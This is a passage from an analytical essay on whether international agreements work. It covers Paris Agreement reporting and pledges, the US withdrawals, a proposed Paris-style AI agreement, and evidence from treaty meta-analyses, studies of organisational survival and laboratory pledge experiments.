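The first transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. An early count suggests that a little under half of the 195 members reported on time or soon after (Sustainability Online, *90 parties to the Paris Agreement have submitted Biennial Transparency Reports*). A UN official counted 103 reports in June 2025 (Global Issues, *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62*, 2025). The total reached 130 in 2026, including 88 from developing countries (PATPA, *Topic 1.1.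 Transparency Outlook*).

Two-thirds of members have therefore reported at least once, well above the arms register's 39 percent. Among countries that could not choose their own reporting date, 105 had met all the reporting requirements by July 2026 and 14 had not. Money probably helped. C2ES's *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025) notes that a fund for building reporting skills secured support for every developing country's first two reports. Chayes and Chayes would have recommended this kind of support.

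Governments were much later with their new targets, which were due in February 2025 and run to 2035. The compliance committee's running totals give the later figures here:

| Date | Countries with a new target |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 |
| 2 October 2025 | 64 |
| March 2026 | 139 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 |

The United States was one of the 13 countries that met the deadline. Its outgoing government had submitted a target shortly before President Trump took office and ordered the withdrawal.

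The committee opened 208 cases in 2025, more than the agreement has members, because some countries had missed both a target and a report. By July 2026, 45 countries still had no new target, though Oman published one soon afterwards. Twelve had ignored the committee's repeated questions, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026), and the committee's next step was to invite them to a meeting.

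The committee's letters may have hurried some governments, but most of the late targets arrived in the months around the November 2025 summit in Brazil. Ministers who attend a summit without a target have to explain why in front of journalists, which may put more pressure on them than a letter does.

A second round of transparency reports is due on 31 December 2026, and Colombia filed the first of them in August. This round will test whether governments report regularly better than the first round did. The 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey, didn't make national targets any easier to compare. Governments failed to agree on guidance about what a target should contain and put the question off until the next session (Chatterjee and Kung, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026). They also rejected the summit's main political text, although they adopted many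 smaller decisions (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

### Lower projections and cheaper solar panels

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly estimate of how much the world will warm by 2100. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, it expected 3 to 3.5°C. Its recent estimates are lower:

| Year of estimate | If current policies continue | If countries also meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
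| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Small year-to-year changes in projected warming are weak evidence of the agreement's effect. Of the improvement in 2025, 0.1°C came from new methods, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C, so the new pledges had "barely moved the needle" (Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025)). The outlook under the pledges worsened in 2026 because of that withdrawal and revised figures for past emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

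Emissions have also grown more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that they rose by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have risen by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. Ten years at the faster rate would have put 2025 emissions at nearly 64 billion tonnes instead of 58.4 billion. But the pandemic and slower growth in Chinese heavy industry contributed to that difference of about 9 percent, so the agreement can't account for all of it.

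UNEP gives the Paris Agreement a key role in lowering warming projections and encouraging renewable energy (Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025)). The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) instead attributes the lower projection to the rapid spread of solar panels and electric cars in China and Europe. Since 2015, the world's solar capacity has grown seven times faster than expected, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). Solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades before 2015, helped by German subsidies and Chinese factories, and a government may well choose the cheapest electricity regardless of what it has promised.

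The two explanations overlap, because panels get cheaper as factories make more of them. The price has historically fallen by roughly 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubled. At that rate, if the agreement led countries to install 25 percent more panels than they otherwise would have, the price would be about 7 percent lower, and the agreement could explain that part of the fall. But nobody knows whether the right figure is 25 percent or close to zero, and industrial policy would have produced much of the growth anyway.

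UNEP's 2026 review of more than 220 climate policies found that many had cut emissions. This is good evidence that the policies work, but governments might have adopted them without the Paris Agreement, to reduce air pollution or spending on imported fuel.

The content of the pledges is a reason for doubt. Analysts think China can easily meet its promise to cut emissions by at least 7 percent by 2035, and the latest pledges from Russia and Turkey appear weaker than what their existing policies would deliver. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect countries that set their own targets to choose targets like these. Even if every country kept its pledge, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, while UNEP's lowest path back to 1.5°C requires a 45 percent cut.

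I would give the Paris Agreement some credit for national targets, which many countries didn't have before 2015, and much less for the fall in projected warming.

 

Even a measure of whether countries meet their pledges can mislead. The gap between what countries pledged and what their policies would achieve appeared to narrow in 2026, largely because UNEP had removed the American pledge from its calculations (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). The United States had left with a large unmet pledge, which made the remaining members look more reliable.

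### The American withdrawals

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined under President Biden in February 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026. President Trump also included the climate convention in his January 2026 memorandum on withdrawals. The United States gave formal notice that it was leaving the convention on 27 February, and its exit takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

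In 2025, while the United States was still bound by both treaties, its Environmental Protection Agency withheld the country's emissions data from the UN for the first time (Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026)). The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, then obtained the inventory under a freedom of information law and published it. The treaty's own procedures provided no comparable way to obtain the data.

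No country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement in either of Trump's terms (El País' *La soledad climática de Estados Unidos* (2026)). Even Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, is close to Trump, has stayed (The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026)). A government that dislikes climate policy gains little by leaving, because it can stay in and do less.

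Several governments have weakened their climate policies. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, report that the European Union softened its targets for phasing out petrol cars, New Zealand lowered its methane target, and Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge and a planned cap on oil and gas emissions. Nepal's finance minister, Swarnim Waglé, told them that other countries retreat when the United States does. Voters in these places were also worried about the cost of living, so the American exit may not have been the main reason.

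Canada left Kyoto when it was about to miss a binding limit, and the United States left Paris even though it faced no penalty for missing its target. Removing the penalties may have helped to bring countries in, but it didn't stop a government that objected to the agreement itself from leaving.

### An AI agreement on the Paris model

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues for modelling an AI agreement on Paris. AI's risks cross borders, as emissions do, and the costs of dealing with them fall unevenly. Kyoto's negotiated limits probably discouraged some large polluters from joining, whereas Paris attracted over 190 members by letting each set its own target. A further hope is that a broad agreement would show that rival powers can still cooperate.

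Under such an AI agreement, a government might promise to have independent experts test a certain share of its companies' most capable models before release. It would report every two years, foreign experts would review the report, and all members would periodically add up their efforts. Governments could begin without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, which they have not managed since the Bletchley summit.

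The article acknowledges that under the Paris model countries can choose weak targets, and may hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. According to the article, the United States and China would probably restrain themselves less readily in AI than in climate policy, because many Americans fear that regulation would help Chinese firms. It reports that most experts who compare the two fields recommend a scientific monitoring body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead of a treaty.

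The rivalry matters because a strategic lead changes the incentive to cheat. In the earlier fishing example, each country got 3 if both kept the limit and 1 if both broke it, and a cheater got 5 until the other found out. Cheap clean energy makes cheating on emissions less attractive, which would lower the 5. A military or economic lead in AI would raise it. The table shows how much weight (δ) a country must put on the next period for restraint to pay:

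| Cheater's payoff | Lowest δ if discovery takes one period | Lowest δ if it takes four |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (cheap clean energy) | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 5 (original example) | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 9 (strategic lead) | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Even the last row rests on the assumption that the cheater falls back to 1 once the other country responds. If its lead were permanent and still worth 4 a period, restraint would never be the better choice, however quickly the other country found out.

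Reporting every two years also suits climate change better than AI, because the climate changes more slowly. Five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, so a report that arrives two or three years late can still be useful. In that time an AI developer could release several generations of models. A rival can also learn little of use from an emissions inventory, whereas a detailed account of what a model can do might help it catch up.

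Wide membership is the Paris Agreement's greatest strength, but it would matter less in an AI agreement. Nearly every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a few have companies that build frontier models. An AI agreement with 190 members that left out both the United States and China would cover very little of the activity that worries people.

Defenders of the Paris model can answer that climate policy also involves rivalry. Governments compete over steel, cars and solar panels, yet they have published their emissions for decades. Some AI safety measures reduce a developer's lead only slightly, and a government could report on those first. That would probably be enough to start an agreement, but it would leave out any measure that required a country to give up an advantage.

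## What studies of many treaties and laboratory experiments show

Any single agreement can be an exception because of its circumstances. For example, frosts in Brazil affected coffee prices, satellites could observe Russian missile silos, and solar panels were getting cheaper before governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Researchers have tried to find general patterns by pooling studies of many treaties, tracing when international organisations cease to exist, and running experiments in which they set the rules.

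### Which treaties have measurable effects

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, asked whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effect statistically. Only 82 gave enough detail for their results to be combined, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as a co-author explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

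Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security, the team found no measurable effect in the intended direction. A summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, also compares four design features of the treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was associated with larger effects, but transparency, oversight and complaint procedures were not, which is discouraging for an agreement that relies on reports.

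The team's method of combining studies may exaggerate the gap between trade treaties and the others. It converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If one study finds that a trade treaty raised trade by 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.5, its Z-statistic is 4. If another finds that an environmental treaty cut pollution by 20 percent, with a standard error of 15, its Z-statistic is only 1.3, although the effect is ten times as large. Trade researchers often have decades of figures for thousands of pairs of countries, so they can detect effects that they could not detect in a small set of pollution data. Poirier and Hoffman accept that there may be too few rigorous studies of some of the other treaties.

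### Does enforcement cause the difference?

Governments choose which treaties to join and which penalties to accept, so a treaty with penalties may differ from one without them in many other ways. For example, suppose 50 of 100 countries are going to cut their pollution whatever happens, and a treaty with no effect attracts 40 of them and 10 of the others. Eighty percent of members then cut their pollution, compared with 20 percent of non-members, and a researcher who compared only these rates would credit the treaty with the difference. Penalties could widen this gap, because a government that expects to break the rules has more reason to stay out.

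Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how often this problem misleads researchers. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies on subjects that had little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy. They added a variable to each analysis for whether a country belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" in about 34 percent of the analyses, although chance alone should have produced one in only about 10 percent.

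WTO membership might affect some of those outcomes, so Chaudoin and colleagues repeated the test with a treaty on trade in endangered species. They again found far too many effects, including an 8.1 percent fall in infant mortality. The usual statistical corrections didn't solve the problem and sometimes created new false results.

This bias usually makes treaties look better than they are. It therefore casts more doubt on the success of trade treaties than on the finding that most other treaties had no measurable effect. The bias can also make treaties look worse than they are. Hoffman and colleagues found that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards. Nearly every country has joined that convention, which leaves hardly any countries outside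 it for comparison.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) points out that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them, so none of this proves that treaties only attract countries that would have complied anyway. In the example above, the treaty might have persuaded a few of the 10 reluctant members to cut their pollution, and comparing members with non-members would still overstate its effect.

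The definition of enforcement also matters. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the published plan for the review, listed "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties. In the interview with Nautilus, Poirier described enforcement more narrowly, as a specific consequence delivered by a court, committee or other legal authority. Published reports can lead to naming and shaming, so under the broader definition some benefits of reporting could be counted as benefits of enforcement.

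Trade treaties worked whether or not they contained enforcement mechanisms. One likely reason is that a country can respond to a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty doesn't mention penalties. It can't easily respond in kind to another government's torture or secret weapons research. The review is reasonable evidence that penalties help, but Poirier and Hoffman go too far in concluding that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without penalties. To support that conclusion, they would need to know what the same governments would have done under the same treaty without penalties.

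Studies that measured a treaty's effect at signature found larger effects than those that measured it at ratification or later, which is another reason for caution. Poirier thinks negotiations may change behaviour through press attention and contact between officials. Or governments may sign when they are already about to change their policies. The rush of AI safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025 fits the first explanation better, since a deadline seems to have caused it.

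### How often international organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had ceased to exist, about half within 20 years of their founding.

The work continued after some of these deaths. Successors took over from 61 of the organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. The other 117, about a fifth of all those founded, dissolved, expired, faded away or ended in unknown circumstances. The average age at death was 23 years, which understates how long organisations last because it excludes those that still exist.

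Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used survival analysis, which relates an organisation's features to its risk of ending in any given year, and found that technical and scientific bodies had roughly 40 percent less risk than economic ones. Global organisations had a much lower risk than regional ones. Both patterns appeared in the First World War, which ended only 2 of 19 technical organisations but 9 of 12 European ones. Several that survived, including the postal and telecommunication unions, dealt with coordination problems such as common standards, so few governments gained anything by ending them.

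Organisations with more members also had a lower risk of ceasing to exist. Ten extra members corresponded to roughly a quarter less risk, but this may partly be because organisations that succeed for other reasons attract more members.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, looked for features that help an organisation withstand pressure. They followed 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014 and counted outright death separately from replacement and absorption. Secretariat size stood out, with organisations of more than 50 staff having a 77 to 90 percent lower risk of death in any given year than otherwise similar smaller ones, depending on the version of the analysis.

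A small organisation with a 1 percent chance of dying each year has about a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years. Cutting the yearly risk by 80 percent raises that to about 90 percent. Only four large organisations in the sample died outright, including the League of Nations and the Soviet bloc's economic council, Comecon.

Staff can find compromises, look for new work and lobby for money when a member stops paying. But governments also give more staff to organisations they value, and those would probably last longer anyway. Debre and Dijkstra also lacked exact staff numbers for 50 organisations, mostly ones that had failed. They counted these as small unless other records showed signs of a sizeable staff, so they may have misclassified some large organisations that failed. They also added several prominent organisations to their random sample, such as the UN and NATO, which are both large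 and still operating.

Organisations whose treaties allowed withdrawal or amendment ceased to exist about as often as others, which casts some doubt on the common argument that a loose agreement lasts because it can adapt. The coffee organisation is an exception to the staffing pattern, as it has survived even though its main staff shrank to fewer than 50 after it lost its quotas.

In this sample, wars between members didn't clearly raise an organisation's risk of death, whereas Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found waves of deaths around the world wars and the end of the Cold War. These findings are less contradictory than they look, because a dispute between two members is a much smaller shock than a world war, and an organisation can outlast many such disputes.

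### Organisations that exist in name only

An organisation can hold meetings for years without making any progress. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 economic organisations over the period from 1948 to 2013 and classified about 52 percent as alive, 38 percent as "zombies" and 10 percent as dead.

Gray first checked whether each organisation was still active in a given year. For those that were, she compared trade among the members with the amount a standard model would predict from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. She classed an organisation as alive if its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a zombie if they traded less.

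Different definitions explain much of the variation between the three studies:

| Study | Sample | Dead | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 organisations | 39 percent | None, since replacements and mergers count as deaths |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 organisations | 24 percent | 17 percent replaced or absorbed |
| Gray | 70 economic organisations | About 10 percent | About 38 percent zombies |

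Trade is a crude test of an organisation's usefulness, because members may trade a lot for other reasons and an organisation may do good work on something else. The West African economic community, ECOWAS, did little for trade but built a respected peacekeeping force. By a similar test, the coffee organisation would be a zombie if its job were still to steady prices, yet governments use its statistics. In a more recent policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past, and adds "change" as a separate category. That category would suit a body that has lost its quotas and taken up other work.

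Zombie organisations were more common where the secretariat had little independence or was in a city where good staff were hard to attract. Gray measured how hard it was to attract staff by the extra pay that the US State Department gives employees posted to difficult places. This measure is indirect, because a city's crime and poor services may also reflect wider problems in the region. Some zombies recover, such as the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation that met in full in 2012 for the first time in 18 years.

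An organisation can also survive the loss of a member. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (Borzyskowski and Vabulas) finds that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's end, but that the departure of a region's dominant power can prompt reform and even bring countries back. The American withdrawals of 2026 therefore won't necessarily close the cotton committee or the lead and zinc group.

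All three studies of survival cover organisations with a secretariat or headquarters. The Paris Call has neither, so none of the samples would have included it. Nobody could dissolve it as governments dissolve an organisation, but no staff would work to keep it going.

### Does reporting itself change behaviour?

Some of the most encouraging evidence on self-reporting comes from *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), in which Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons studied the UN Convention Against Torture. Its members are supposed to report every four years to a committee of independent experts. Creamer and Simmons collected the reports, compared countries' participation with later levels of torture, and found that torture tended to decline in countries that took part repeatedly.

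In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), Creamer and Simmons documented four ways this might happen, drawing on several human rights treaties. Officials who defend a report to the committee may come to accept its standards. Ministries may learn to collect figures and notice problems. Campaigners, journalists and opposition politicians can use the review to demand changes. The committee's conclusions can also help develop the law, including in national courts.

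Only some of these routes depend on domestic freedoms. A ministry can learn from compiling a report even in a country without a free press, but public pressure requires someone who can safely contradict the government. Campaign groups often send the committee "shadow reports" with their own evidence, which the experts can use to check the official account. Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties help most in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because people there have both a reason to use the treaty and some chance of success.

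The main weakness is again that governments choose how much to take part. A new government that wants to end torture may also send its reports on time, which would make reporting look like the cause of its reforms. Torture is also hard to measure. If reporting exposes hidden abuses, a country can appear to get worse while it is improving. The estimated effect of reporting could therefore be too high or too low.

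These results may be compatible with the finding of Hoffman and colleagues that transparency made no difference. Their pooled review compared treaties with and without transparency procedures, while Creamer and Simmons compared countries that used one procedure more or less fully. A duty to report could have little effect on average because many governments ignore it, and still help in the countries that take it seriously.

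Self-reports on health are less trusted. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025) notes that experts regularly question countries' yearly reports on their own readiness for epidemics, because governments can manipulate them. Outside evaluations are meant to correct this, but they are voluntary and countries make limited use of them.

The Hiroshima reports on AI resemble the health reports more than the torture reports. Companies don't have to defend their reports in a public hearing, and the OECD doesn't invite shadow reports from employees or outside researchers. Journalists and campaigners can still read what companies publish, so domestic pressure is possible, but the process does little to help them.

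### Pledges and penalties in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to join, because the researcher decides which groups play under which rules. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. A token was worth 1 to a player who kept it, while a token put in the common pot paid 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total.

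The game is a restraint problem with four players. Each player gets 32 if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute everything gets 44, and the others get 24 each.

In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, contributions fell over time. But when players could both see what each of the others had given and pay to reduce the earnings of those who gave little, contributions rose almost to the maximum. Governments are often less willing than these players to punish others when doing so also harms themselves.

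Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2016) tested something closer to the Paris Agreement in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*. Players in small groups decided how much real money to contribute to reduce a shared risk. Before contributing, they proposed a target for the group and each made a non-binding pledge. In some groups, players could also judge one another's efforts but not impose a penalty.

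The review led players to propose higher targets and pledge more, but they didn't contribute significantly more. Promising more was easy, and the prospect of disapproval wasn't enough to make them follow through.

An earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found a situation in which pledges worked. Groups of ten would suffer a large loss unless they contributed enough in total. When they knew that the threshold was exactly 150, most groups agreed how to share the cost and avoided the loss. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, they contributed far too little. With a known threshold, a player who held back could cause the whole group to suffer the loss, so keeping the pledge was in that player's own interest. Uncertainty about the threshold removed that incentive, so the problem became one of restraint rather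 than coordination.

Reputation may matter more in real diplomacy than it did in the laboratory, because governments face voters and deal with one another for decades, whereas the students played for only an hour. But governments also have far more money at stake, and they can hide what they do more easily than players whose contributions appear on a screen.

### Where the findings agree and conflict

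The experiments strengthen the case for enforcement because penalties raised contributions even though the players hadn't chosen their own rules. Their results are also consistent with the pooled studies' finding that review without consequences does little when the problem is getting parties to restrain themselves. Creamer and Simmons's results suggest an exception where people can use the report to put pressure on their own government. The experiments lacked this pressure because each player represented only himself or herself.

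The designs that make agreements effective seem to differ from those that help them last. Hoffman and colleagues found hints that treaties negotiated by smaller groups had larger effects. Poirier, speaking to Nautilus, mentioned groups of fewer than about five countries and thought they might have more in common or feel more accountable to one another. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with more members lasted longer. A few governments could negotiate strict rules first and admit others later, but the newcomers would then have to accept rules they hadn't written.

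The known-threshold experiment suggests a practical use for shared AI test results. If governments could agree on a level of capability at which a model becomes seriously dangerous, some might hold back out of self-interest. Evaluations haven't yet identified such a level nearly as precisely as the experiment's threshold of 150. A government that believed the danger would fall mainly on others, or that it could control the model itself, would still have a reason to go ahead.
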